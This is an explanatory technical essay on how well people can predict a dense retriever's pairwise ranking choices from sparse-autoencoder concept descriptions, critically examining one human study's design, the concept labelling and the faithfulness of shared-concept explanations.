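# How well people predict a ranking model's pairwise preferences from learned concept explanations

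## Ranking models and the test of predicting their choices

A ranking model, or ranker, is a program that scores each item in a collection for a query and sorts the items by score. Search engines use rankers to order web pages, and question-answering systems use them to find passages that a language model uses to write an answer. Older rankers apply a formula that a person can read, typically one that counts the words a query and a document share. Neural rankers compute the score using a network with millions of weights learned in training, which makes them better at ranking but much harder to understand. In *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2023) point out that nobody can clearly trace a neural ranker's decisions to specific parts of the documents, which is a handicap when a ranking is wrong.

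One proposed remedy is to split the ranker's internal vectors into concepts with a small network called a sparse autoencoder, describe each concept in a few words, and give people the descriptions. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, did this and reported that people with the descriptions could tell which of two passages the ranker placed higher in 90% to 94% of cases. How strongly this result supports a claim of interpretability depends on what people had to predict and how well they would have done without any help.

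### From two passages to an order

The ranker in that experiment, SimLM, is a dense retriever. It turns the query and the passage into separate vectors, each a list of 768 numbers, and scores the pair by how similar the two vectors are. In *SimLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe building it at Microsoft from an earlier language model called BERT.

The model's download page, Hugging Face's *SimLM*, has a worked example with the query "what is qa" and two passages. The first passage defines quality assurance, and the second gives the usual length of the Super Bowl. The network produces a vector for each word or piece of a word in the query, plus one for a marker at the start. The code keeps only the marker's vector and rescales it to length one. It then does the same for each passage separately, so the network never processes a passage together with the query. Next, the code multiplies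 the query's vector by each passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. Because the vectors have length one, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from -1 to 1. The passage with the higher cosine ranks first.

Everything therefore hangs on where the network places each text among all possible vectors, and two stages of training settle that. In the first, Wang and colleagues paired the network with a deliberately weak second network that had to restore corrupted text with the help of the marker's vector, so the main network had to pack as much of the passage as it could into that one vector. In the second, they used queries that came with a passage labelled as answering them, and adjusted the weights to make this loss small:

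$$-\log\frac{\phi(q,d^+)}{\phi(q,d^+)+\sum_i\left(\phi(q,n_i)+\phi(d^+,n_i)\right)},\qquad \phi(a,b)=\exp\left(\frac{\cos(h_a,h_b)}{0.02}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d^+$ is the labelled passage, the $n_i$ are other passages, and $h$ is the vector of a text. The loss falls when the labelled passage moves closer to the query than the other passages. The finished model also learned to imitate a cross-encoder, a slower ranker that reads the query and passage together and can account for how their words interact.

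Nothing in this procedure specifies what each position in the vector should represent. Park and colleagues note that rotating all the vectors together leaves the cosines between them unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any one of the 768 numbers to mean something by itself.

SimLM was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with about 503,000 training queries. The queries come from real users of the Bing search engine, according to Sentence Transformers' *MSMARCO Models (Version 2)*. Often only one passage per query has a positive label, according to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* by Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020). For finer testing, they organised a yearly competition, the TREC Deep Learning Track, in which assessors graded passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer). *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning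 track* by Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) reports 9,260 grades for 43 queries in 2019 and 11,386 for 54 queries in 2020.

### Preference and relevance

The assessors' grades record relevance, a human judgment of how well a passage answers a query. A pairwise preference means only that the ranker scores one of two items higher for a given query, whether or not a person would agree.

A good ranker usually prefers the passage that better answers the query, but not always. Park and colleagues give an example from SimLM. The query is "which pathogen depends on living cells", and the passage labelled as relevant explains that viruses need a living host to replicate. SimLM left that passage out of its top 1,000 but ranked a passage about immune defences in multicellular organisms near the top. Someone predicting which of the two SimLM prefers should pick the immune system passage, even though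 it does not answer the question.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) set out to produce such failures. For each of 250 factual queries, they assembled two documents. One contained a sentence with the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. The other, a foil, gave the name of the query's subject twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject without answering the query. For a query about the publisher of the video game Assassin's Creed Unity, the foil gave the title twice and then said that the game had received mixed reviews, while the other document named Ubisoft in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. Eight retrieval models, not including SimLM, scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs.

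These pairs are a stress test and do not resemble ordinary search results. On them, a person who predicted these rankers' choices by picking the document with the answer would be right at most 8% of the time, while a person who knew that short texts and repeated names raise the score would be right at least 92% of the time.

Less contrived influences, such as passage length and the position of evidence, also shift scores. Sentence Transformers' *MSMARCO Models* states that models tuned for cosine similarity favour shorter passages, while those tuned for dot product favour longer ones. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) moved the same piece of evidence to ten different places within a document. Similarity was highest when the evidence was near the start for models trained on early evidence, and near the end for models trained on late evidence.

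A ranker's scores can also depend on what its underlying language model has already learned. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) wrote pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they named. One answer in each pair was more familiar, meaning that the model gave it a higher probability before any retrieval. All eight retrievers tested scored the sentence with the familiar answer higher more often than the half of pairs expected if the answer made no difference. The gap in scores tended to grow with the gap in familiarity (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). A weaker correlation (0.13 to 0.30) remained when the sentence with the familiar answer stated the wrong relation. The study kept only cases in which the model favoured the expected answer, so its results do not show how common the effect is among queries in general.

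This matters for explanations because careful reading helps people least in predicting the ranker's choices on these pairs. An explanation that leaves out length, position or familiarity may still sound sensible, but it will not help its reader predict those choices.

### Simulation as a test of understanding

In 2017, machine learning had many methods that were said to make models interpretable but no agreed way to check them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized the field for relying on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Among other remedies, they proposed two tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the model's output and must say how the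 input would have to change for the output to be different.

Both tasks measure what Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call simulatability, which is whether a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They also changed the second task so that the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the new output, which is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent edits. Later work mostly follows a similar design. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, the predictor sees a model's answer to one question about a text and must predict its answer to a different question about the same text, first without an explanation and then with one.

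In the forward task for a ranker, a person sees a query, two passages and an explanation, and says which passage scored higher. Park and colleagues used this kind of task in their experiment. In a counterfactual task, the person would know the original order and predict whether an edit would flip it, such as moving the answering sentence of the lower-scoring passage to the front. The counterfactual task is probably harder. People can answer many forward questions from a general sense of what the passages are about, but the effect of an edit depends on which features the score responds to, and by how much.

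Hase and Bansal argue that someone who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs shows an understanding of why the model produces its outputs. A person who understands how a ranker arrives at its scores can apply that understanding to a new pair, and mistakes in their account will eventually lead to wrong predictions. Each prediction can be checked against the ranker's own scores, which determine the correct answer for every pair.

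If people cannot predict a ranker's choices after studying an explanation, the explanation did not give them the information they needed. Correct predictions are weaker evidence that the explanation worked, because people may have reached them another way. Most people can predict what a pocket calculator will show for 12 × 12 without knowing how its circuits work, because they know the right answer and trust the device to give it. Similarly, people can read both passages and guess that the ranker will prefer the more relevant one.

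Predicting a model's choices is a much more demanding test than asking people whether an explanation seems good. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list the second option, under the name "binary forced choice", in which people pick the better of two explanations, not one of two model outputs. Hase and Bansal collected both predictions and ratings from 32 undergraduates, who worked with models that classified film reviews and predicted incomes. The students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual task. An explanation that combined four methods was among the best rated but brought no clear gain in prediction. This is a single study and did not test rankers, but it is reason enough not to treat favourable ratings as a measure of understanding.

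### Why a choice between two

Hase and Bansal's participants had to predict a category, such as a positive or a negative review. A ranker instead outputs a number that means little on its own. This is because, as Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explain then Rank*, almost all neural rankers learn to put documents in the right relative order, and the usual ranking losses do not change if one adds a constant to every score. In the SimLM formula above, adding $c$ to every cosine multiplies every $\phi$ by $\exp(c/0.02)$, which cancels out of the fraction. Dividing by 0.02 also magnifies small differences. A passage whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's has a $\phi$ about 2.7 times as large, and a lead of 0.1 makes it about 148 times as large. For the cross-encoder that accompanies SimLM, Hugging Face tells users only that the score has no fixed range and that higher means more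 relevant.

Some applications need scores that are meaningful on their own. An advertising system has to estimate how likely a click is to estimate revenue, and *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) treats converting ranking scores into such estimates as a separate problem. Without that conversion, asking people to predict a ranker's score would mostly test whether they had learned an arbitrary scale. Asking them which of two passages scored higher tests only whether they can predict the order, which is what training was meant to get right. That question is also more natural for people, if Yu and colleagues are right that judging which of two documents is more relevant is much easier than judging whether one document is sufficient.

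Pairwise choices also preserve the full order. A ranking of $n$ passages is equivalent to the answers to $n(n-1)/2$ questions about which of two passages ranks higher, or 499,500 questions for 1,000 passages. No experiment can ask people all of them, so the result will depend on which pairs the experimenters draw. A two-way choice does discard the margin, so a pair that the ranker scores almost equally counts as much as a pair it scores far apart, such as quality assurance and the Super Bowl.

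Guessing between two options is right 50% of the time on average, provided that the higher-scoring passage is as likely to appear first as second. Over 200 pairs, someone who guesses will score between about 43% and 57% roughly 95% of the time, so a group that reaches 90% is not guessing. But people can beat 50% without an explanation by reading both passages and picking the more relevant one, and the better the ranker, the more often this works. To measure this baseline, an experimenter has to run a control condition in which people see the same pairs with no explanation or a scrambled one.

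## How concepts are learned from a ranker and put into words

Since single positions in SimLM's vectors need not mean anything, Park and colleagues looked for directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of all 768 numbers, and a text's vector can extend a long way along it or not at all. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but many thousands that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode more features than they have dimensions, which works because any one text needs only a few features. If that is right, a few directions from a large set should be enough to rebuild each vector, and people may be able to understand what the directions mean.

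### Training the sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. An encoder turns SimLM's vector $h$ into a long list of activations $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the vector:

$$z=\text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i z_i v_i$$

The list has 32 times as many entries as the vector, which makes 24,576 latent concepts. Each concept $i$ has its own direction $v_i$, and training keeps every direction at length one, so that only the activation $z_i$ determines how much of it goes into the rebuilt vector. The bias $b$ is a fixed vector that the decoder adds for every text. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

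$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda L_{\text{aux}},\qquad \lambda=0.0625$$

The first part is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. On its own, it would favour using thousands of small activations per text, too many for anyone to read. The BatchTopK rule prevents this by keeping only the $n\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ texts and setting the rest to zero. With the batches of 4,096 texts that Park and colleagues used and $k=32$, it keeps about 131,000 of 100 million activations. A text with a lot in it can therefore keep more than 32 concepts and a simple one fewer. After training there are no batches, so a fixed threshold replaces the rule. This threshold is the $k$-th highest activation in a text, averaged over all the data.

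The first part of the loss does not correct a concept that is never selected, so the concept stays useless. The auxiliary part, $L_{\text{aux}}$, uses concepts that have been inactive for 20 training steps in a separate reconstruction, so that they can become active again. It probably does not reactivate all of them. When Park and colleagues built a search index from the $k=32$ version, keeping at most 24 concepts per passage, only 11,709 different concepts appeared in it.

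The training data were SimLM's vectors for all the passages and training queries in MS MARCO, about 9.3 million texts. Training one SAE took just under six hours on a single graphics card. The loss rewards the SAE for reproducing each vector separately, without relevance labels or query-passage pairings, so it only indirectly rewards preserving the order in which SimLM ranks passages.

### From thirty passages to eight words

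At this point a concept is only a direction with a number. To name the concept, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model, the 30 MS MARCO passages that activate the concept most, along with their activations. They asked the model to find the common pattern and summarize it in one to eight words, without listing alternative interpretations.

Some descriptions are specific, such as "Pregnancy milestones and fetal development anxieties". Others suggest that a concept tracks a word rather than an idea. For example, "Dual focus on bearded dragons and human beards" presumably describes a direction that responds to beards of any kind. Still others, such as "Structured informative content with clear factual descriptions", are so general that they would fit most web pages.

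The procedure has two weak points. The prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini only the passages that activate a concept most strongly, while a person who reads the description later will usually meet the concept in a passage that activates it much less. The prompt also included no passages in which the concept was inactive, so nothing in it would expose a description that is too broad. When Shin and Kim (2026) labelled concepts from another text-embedding model, E5, in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, they added a safeguard by letting the language model mark a concept as unlabelable if its ten top sentences had nothing clear in common. Even so, one of their concepts responds to "Ajax" whether it is a football club, a warship or a Greek hero, so a short label for it can be accurate without telling a reader which Ajax is meant.

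Another problem is that vague concepts tend to be the most active. Park and colleagues give the example of a passage listing 1960s prices for a gallon of gas, a new car and a house. Its strongest concept by far is number 8033, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with an activation of 4.943. Number 8983, on financial and social benchmarks around 1960, fits the passage better but has an activation of only 0.903.

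Their remedy is inverse document frequency (IDF), a weight that search engines have long used to discount common words. They multiply each activation by

$$\text{idf}(i)=\log\frac{|D|}{1+|\{d\in D: z_{d,i}>0\}|}$$

where $D$ is the set of all passages and the denominator counts the passages in which concept $i$ is active. After weighting, the 1960 concept rises to 5.801 and the one about definitions falls to 0.00. With natural logarithms, these figures imply that the 1960 concept is active in roughly one passage in 600 and the other in practically all of them. Concept 3486, "Fact-based encyclopedic descriptive prose", which is active in about one passage in six, goes from 0.555 to 0.981 and drops below two concepts about incomes and about the culture of the period.

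The weighted list is a better summary of what the passage is about but a less accurate record of what SimLM computes, because the cosine contains no such weights. Suppose concept 8033 is active in a query, and its activation is 4.9 in one passage and 4.4 in another. The full difference affects the rebuilt score, but a person reading the weighted list sees zero for both passages. The list can also exaggerate the effect of a rare concept, because a reader who multiplies its weighted activation in the query by its weighted activation in the passage applies the IDF weight twice.

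### What a list of shared concepts leaves out

The natural way to explain a high score is to point to the concepts that are active in both the query and the passage. How much of the score that covers follows from the decoder equation. Writing out the dot product of a rebuilt query vector and a rebuilt passage vector gives

$$\hat h_q\cdot\hat h_d=\underbrace{\sum_i z_{q,i}z_{d,i}}_{\text{shared concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j}z_{q,i}z_{d,j}(v_i\cdot v_j)}_{\text{cross terms}}+\underbrace{b\cdot\sum_i z_{q,i}v_i+b\cdot\sum_j z_{d,j}v_j+b\cdot b}_{\text{bias terms}}$$

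Each pairing of a query concept with a passage concept contributes one term, which is the product of their activations scaled by the overlap between their directions. When both are the same concept, the overlap is $v_i\cdot v_i=1$, so the term is just the product of the activations. The overlap between different concepts would be zero if all directions were at right angles, but 24,576 directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions.

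In a comparison of two passages for the same query, the bias terms that involve only the query, or only $b$, cancel because they are the same for both passages. The term $b\cdot\sum_j z_{d,j}v_j$ does not cancel, and adds the same bonus or penalty to a passage's dot product with every query. SimLM also uses cosines, so the dot product must be divided by the lengths of the rebuilt vectors, and the length of the passage's vector can affect the order. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct can also affect the order.

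Each cross term is small, but there are many of them. Shin and Kim measured a mean cosine of about 0.04 between the directions of their SAE for E5. For example, if a query and a passage each have 32 active concepts, five of them shared, and every activation is 1, the shared concepts contribute 5. The 1,019 cross terms would add about 41 if each had an overlap of 0.04. If positive and negative overlaps of that size were equally common and independent, the terms would mostly cancel, leaving about 1.3 in either direction. Nobody has published the corresponding mean cosine for SimLM, and the real overlaps will depend on which concepts the texts activate.

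This can mislead, as it does for the query about pathogens, where SimLM preferred a passage on immune defences to the labelled passage on viruses. Park and colleagues list the strongest concepts in all three texts, with their IDF-weighted activations, and attribute the error to a concept about the immune system that the query shares with the immune passage but not the virus passage. However, multiplying the listed activations for each shared concept and adding the products gives 29.4 for the immune passage and 34.5 for the virus passage, the reverse of SimLM's order. The virus passage shares two strong concepts with the query, one about pathogens and one about being alive.

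Part of the reason may be a cross term between concept 4166 in the query and concept 8306 in the immune passage. Both have exactly the same description, "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions", but they do not count as shared because their numbers differ. Treating them as one concept would add 7.8 to the immune passage's total and put it ahead, at 37.2. Either the SAE learned two near-duplicates or one of the concept numbers is a misprint. None of these totals is SimLM's actual score, because the lists include only the strongest concepts and the IDF weights distort the products, but a careful reader of the explanation would probably do this sum.

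Similar duplicates occur elsewhere. In *From Tokens to Concepts*, Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) built a retriever on SAE concepts and found that at least two of them stood for cooking methods and had largely the same words attached.

Search results give a rough idea of how much the omitted terms matter overall. The usual measure on MS MARCO is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, with 0 if none is in the top ten. SimLM averages 0.411, Park and colleagues' rebuilt vectors at $k=32$ average 0.328, and plain products over shared concepts average 0.274. The products were computed from the index that keeps at most 24 concepts per passage, so some of the gap between 0.274 and 0.328 comes from shared concepts that the index dropped, and the rest from the terms that a list of shared concepts omits.

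With IDF weights and adjustments for very strong activations and passage length, the shared concepts reach 0.343, better than the rebuilt vectors. This makes them a good basis for a search engine but not necessarily a closer account of SimLM, because another ranker can find relevant passages as well as SimLM does while ordering the other passages differently.

### Readable or faithful

The parameter $k$ sets how many concepts a text may use on average. To check whether individual concepts are coherent, Park and colleagues ran an intruder test. They took the nine passages that most activate a concept, added one random passage that does not activate it, and had GPT-4.1 mini pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. They then measured reconstruction fidelity in several ways. One was Spearman's rank correlation between SimLM's ranking of passages and the ranking from the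 rebuilt vectors, which equals 1 when the order is identical.

| $k$ | Intruder test accuracy | Reconstruction error | MRR (SimLM: 0.411) | Rank correlation, TREC 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.859 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.928 / 0.927 |
| 48 | 0.829 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.936 / 0.933 |
| 64 | 0.808 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.949 / 0.948 |
| 128 | 0.764 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.959 / 0.956 |

The reconstruction error is a fraction of the error from always guessing the average vector, so the $k=32$ version does not capture 19% of the variation among SimLM's vectors. Going from 32 to 128 concepts nearly halves that error but makes the concepts less coherent. Park and colleagues chose $k=32$ for the descriptions because it did best on the intruder test, so the people in their study worked with the most readable and least faithful of the four versions.

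The same intruder test on SimLM's 768 raw dimensions gave 0.46. This supports learning directions instead of using the raw dimensions, although 0.46 is still well above guessing, so the raw dimensions have some meaning. The test is also fairly lenient, because a passage drawn at random from 8.8 million is usually about something else entirely, and the other nine are the concept's clearest cases. We can therefore learn little from the score about weaker activations, and nothing about the quality of the eight-word description, which the test doesn't use.

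The rank correlation of 0.928 needs similar care. It applies to rebuilt vectors, with all the cross terms and bias terms included, and Park and colleagues report no such figure for the shared concepts alone. It also covers the full ranking, which is mostly passages unrelated to the query, so close pairs can change order even when the correlation is high. The fall in MRR from 0.411 to 0.328 suggests that the order near the top changed more than the correlation might lead one to expect.

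The SAE had also been trained on all of these passages. On two other collections, the same SAE at $k=32$ gave correlations of 0.887 for research articles on COVID-19 and 0.806 for NFCorpus, a small medical collection. Retraining the SAE for two other retrievers gave about 0.86 for TAS-B and 0.91 for GTR-T5. The method therefore works on other collections and retrievers, but with noticeably lower fidelity in most of these cases.

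### Dictionaries trained for retrieval

If the trouble is that the SAE learns to copy vectors and not rankings, one can change the loss. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, did this for a retriever called BGE. To the squared error they added

$$L_{\text{KLD}}=\sum_q\sum_{d\in D^+}P(q,d)\log\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)},\qquad P(q,d)=\frac{e^{f(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'\in D^+}e^{f(q,d')}}$$

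Here $f$ is the retrieval score and $D^+$ the set of relevant documents for a query. $P$ converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the loss grows as the shares from the rebuilt vectors $\hat q$ and $\hat d$ move away from the original ones. This term penalizes an SAE more for errors that change the documents' relative scores than for errors that affect all the documents equally.

Kang and colleagues also measured the shared-concept sum separately. BGE's own MRR on MS MARCO is 0.3605. With 32 active concepts, the rebuilt vectors reach 0.2984 and the shared concepts alone reach 0.2721. With 128, the figures are 0.3455 and 0.3306. Without the extra loss, the shared concepts at 128 reach only 0.2760, so the loss recovers most of the missing MRR. This is the best evidence so far that training can make a list of shared concepts more complete. Kang and colleagues take it as a sign that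 the concepts are faithful to BGE, which is plausible, but MRR again does not show that BGE and the shared concepts order any particular pair the same way.

Their descriptions come from a different procedure, which extracts the words that trigger a concept in the 512 documents that activate it most and has GPT-4o-mini summarize them. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, one of the top five concepts is "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", so the retrieval loss evidently did not separate tennis courts from courts of law.

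Several groups went further in 2026 and built the ranker itself from SAE concepts. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) froze a ready-made SAE for the language model Llama and fine-tuned the language model so that the concepts became useful for search. The score is defined as a sum over shared concepts, with no cross terms or bias, so one can calculate exactly what percentage each concept contributed.

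A concept's contribution to a score can be calculated correctly even if its description is inaccurate. In one example, a Tamil query about how many Indians died under British rule, the ten largest contributions make up about 65% of the right document's score. Most come from sensible concepts, such as mentions of India or of military casualties, but 4.4% comes from "references to corporate structure and business dynamics". The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE concepts, and were written before the fine-tuning, so some may no longer fit well.

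Zong and colleagues' medical search retriever, described in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), uses the same additive score. The text-embedding model stays frozen while the SAE learns both to rebuild vectors and to match each query with its relevant documents. The retriever ranks documents by the cosine between each document's SAE activations and the query's, so again only concepts they share add to the score.

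Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, also left the retriever untouched and trained an SAE on its vectors for single words and word pieces in general web text. They then treated the concepts as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives rare words more weight and repeated words diminishing credit. On five test collections, this method averaged 0.582 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, against 0.381 for plain products of activations. So IDF-style weighting helps SAE concepts find relevant documents here too, as it did for Park and colleagues. But the result is again a new ranker with its own preferences, so explaining its scores does not explain the retriever that supplied the vectors.

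Park and colleagues tested whether people can use the descriptions, but very little of the other work did. Kang and colleagues, Zong and colleagues, and Shin and Kim rely on retrieval scores, statistics and examples. *Xetrieval* (2026) compares seven kinds of SAE on reconstruction error, retrieval with rebuilt vectors and an intruder test judged by a language model. Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort all their concepts into three types, then checked 500 of the answers by hand and agreed with every one. That check covered the labelling but didn't test whether anyone can predict a ranking from the concepts.

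## The pairwise prediction experiment on a dense retriever

Park and colleagues presented their study at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in Suzhou in November 2025. Six graduate students in machine learning, none of them authors, judged 600 pairs of passages. For each pair, they saw the query, both passages and the concept lists for all three texts, then chose the passage they thought SimLM had ranked higher. Each pair apparently went to only one student, or about 100 pairs per student if they were split evenly.

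### What the students saw

The published example of the task uses the query "how is the weather in jamaica". One passage says that Montego Bay, a Jamaican resort, averages 26°C during the day in April, with a little more rain possible than in March. The other describes Jamaica's October rains and the peak of the Caribbean hurricane season. A list below each text gives concept descriptions with their IDF-weighted activations, strongest first, and highlights the shared concepts. The printed lists stop after eleven entries, but the students had longer ones.

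Only three of the printed concepts are shared:

| Shared concept | Query | April passage | October passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical climate, warm and humid all year | 13.24 | 3.65 | 9.29 |
| Seasonal weather patterns | 1.61 | not listed | 3.23 |
| Places named Kingston | 1.38 | not listed | 1.49 |

Multiplying each query activation by the passage activation and adding up the products gives 48.3 for the April passage and 130.3 for the October passage. Almost all of the difference comes from the tropical climate concept. Its IDF weight is the same in both passages, so the weighting cannot explain its higher activation in the October passage. A student who trusted the lists would choose the October passage, but a student who ignored them might too, because only that passage names Jamaica. Park and colleagues do not report which passage SimLM ranked higher.

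The rest of the lists is harder to use. The strongest concept in the April passage, at 8.61, concerns average weather statistics for April. It is not on the query's printed list, although it sounds relevant to a question about the weather. If it is inactive in the query, it can affect the score only through the small cross terms, and a student should mostly disregard it. The query's second strongest concept, at 5.06, concerns monthly weather summaries with temperature and rainfall. Several concepts in the April passage have similar descriptions but different concept numbers, so they do not count as shared. The description of the study mentions no rule for combining the entries and no practice pairs with feedback, so the students seem to have decided for themselves how much weight to give the highlighted concepts, the other concepts and the passages.

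### Which pairs they judged

The queries came from the 2019 and 2020 TREC test sets, in which assessors had graded many passages per query. Park and colleagues called a passage "retrieved" if SimLM ranked it in the top 1,000. They then formed three kinds of pair and drew 100 pairs of each kind at random from each year.

| Passages in the pair | Available pairs, 2019 | Available pairs, 2020 | Accuracy |
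|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both retrieved | 104,529 | 63,035 | 0.903 |
| Two relevant passages, only one retrieved | 196,110 | 84,767 | 0.938 |
| A retrieved irrelevant passage and an unretrieved relevant one | 1,004,471 | 1,099,965 | 0.921 |

Each accuracy is therefore based on 200 pairs, of which the students got about 181, 188 and 184 right. None of the three accuracies gives a whole number of correct answers (0.903 of 200 is 180.6), and Park and colleagues do not explain why. Averaging the six students' scores could produce such values. The highest and lowest accuracies differ by only about seven answers, which could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence for ranking the three kinds by difficulty.

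Wang and colleagues report that SimLM's top 1,000 contains 98.7% of the labelled passages for ordinary MS MARCO queries, most of which have a single labelled passage. The TREC queries have many more relevant passages, sometimes hundreds, and Park and colleagues found that SimLM retrieves only about 77% of them. The remaining 23% or so made it possible to build the pairs with an unretrieved relevant passage.

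When SimLM retrieved only one of the two passages, that passage ranked higher by definition, because the retrieved passages were the top 1,000. The experimenters had to compare actual ranks only when SimLM had retrieved both. They did not select pairs with similar ranks, so an unretrieved passage could have ranked 1,001st or far lower, and two retrieved passages could have been adjacent or hundreds of places apart.

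Drawing pairs at random also gives most of the weight to a few queries, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of relevant passages. Craswell and colleagues list how many passages assessors found relevant to each 2019 query. The Jamaica query has the most, 219, which can form 23,871 pairs, while a query with seven can form 21. By these counts, the top four of the 43 queries account for 53% of all pairs of relevant passages. The counts don't account for which passages SimLM retrieved, so the share in the study will have been somewhat different, but many of the 100 random pairs probably came from the same few queries. The accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how students would do on a new query than accuracy on 100 pairs from 100 queries would be.

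The queries were also not a random sample of searches. For 2019, the organisers considered only queries on which the typical competing system had done neither very well nor very badly, judged by the original MS MARCO labels. Leaving out the queries that rankers handle best may have made the students' task a little harder than it would be for everyday searches.

None of the three kinds of pair compares a retrieved relevant passage with a retrieved irrelevant one, although searchers often see such pairs on a results page. SimLM orders some of these pairs correctly and others incorrectly, so a student could not do well on them by always choosing the more relevant passage or always the less relevant one. The only pairs in the study with both passages in the top 1,000 are those in which both are relevant. The 97 queries have about 48 million pairs within their top 1,000s, and the study drew on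 167,564 of them, or 0.3%. Nobody knows whether the students would have done as well on the rest.

### When the ranker is wrong

The most informative pairs are those in which SimLM retrieved the irrelevant passage but not the relevant one, because they show its mistakes. SimLM made the same kind of mistake on the query about pathogens, which comes from a different set of queries.

A student could ignore the concept lists and always pick the passage that better answers the query. When both passages are relevant, this would work to the extent that SimLM also prefers the better answer. But it should almost always fail on pairs where SimLM preferred an irrelevant passage to a relevant one. The students were right on 92% of those pairs, so they cannot simply have been choosing the passage labeled relevant.

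How strongly this supports the explanations depends on how the passages were labelled. Park and colleagues write that for each query "the official gold document" is positive and all other passages are negative. Read literally, this allows only one relevant passage per query, and so no pairs of two relevant passages. But they had 300,639 such pairs for the 2019 queries (104,529 plus 196,110). Craswell and colleagues count a passage as relevant in yes-or-no measures only if it has one of the two highest grades, 2 or 3, and such passages can form at most 157,414 pairs for those queries. Park and colleagues therefore seem to have also counted passages with grade 1, which assessors gave to passages that seem related to the query but do not answer it.

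The label "irrelevant" is even looser. Assessors graded about 215 passages per query in 2019 and, according to Craswell and colleagues, about 211 in 2020. SimLM retrieved 1,000 passages per query, so on average at least 78% of them had no grade, and Park and colleagues' definition counts all of these as negatives. Most of them probably are irrelevant. In 2019, the assessors started with the ten highest-ranked passages from every competing system, then used software that repeatedly proposed the ungraded passage most likely to be relevant. But they will have missed some relevant passages for queries that have a great many. For the Jamaica query, they graded 492 passages and found 219 relevant, and the passages they didn't read very likely include more.

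Some of these supposed mistakes may therefore be correct rankings. A pair could consist of an ungraded passage that answers the query well and a graded one that is merely on topic. Ranking the first higher would be correct, and a student who picked the better answer would make the same choice as SimLM. The published figures do not show how often this happened among the 200 pairs. Using only retrieved passages with grade 0 and unretrieved passages with grade 3 would have removed most of the doubt.

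It would also help to know what the students were told. If they did these pairs as a separate batch and knew that SimLM had erred in all of them, they could have scored highly by picking the worse answer each time. Park and colleagues do not say whether they mixed the three kinds of pairs.

If most of the labels are right and the students did not know which pairs SimLM had got wrong, 92% is an impressive result, because it would mean the students could tell when the ranker would make a mistake. That is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Still, students cannot always spot such errors from the concept lists. For the pathogen query, a student would have predicted wrongly whether they read the passages or added up the lists.

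### Picking a passage out of ten

Park and colleagues also ran a companion task, again with six graduate students in machine learning. They drew 600 MS MARCO passages at random and converted each into its list of weighted concepts. A student saw the list and ten passages, the original and nine other random ones, and had to pick the one the list came from. Accuracy was 0.943, or about 566 of the 600.

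In the published example, the list has 21 concepts. The strongest is about meanings of the word "forehead", and others are about physical swelling and the layout of medical advice. One of the candidate texts is a string of links on how to cure sunburn on the forehead, various swellings and typhoid. Other candidates are about volcanoes, the calories in a pizza and the city of San José, so a student can easily find the right passage while ignoring the many concepts that have little to do with it. These include the town of Reston, property foreclosure, llamas, and definitions of terms ending in "-oid". Some of them may be responding to pieces of words, since the passage contains "typhoid" and "restylane", the name of a cosmetic filler.

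Without the list, a student would have no way to tell the original passage from the other nine and could do no better than 10% on average. The rise to 94% must come from the list. This is good evidence that people can learn from the descriptions what a passage is about, at least well enough to distinguish it from nine random texts.

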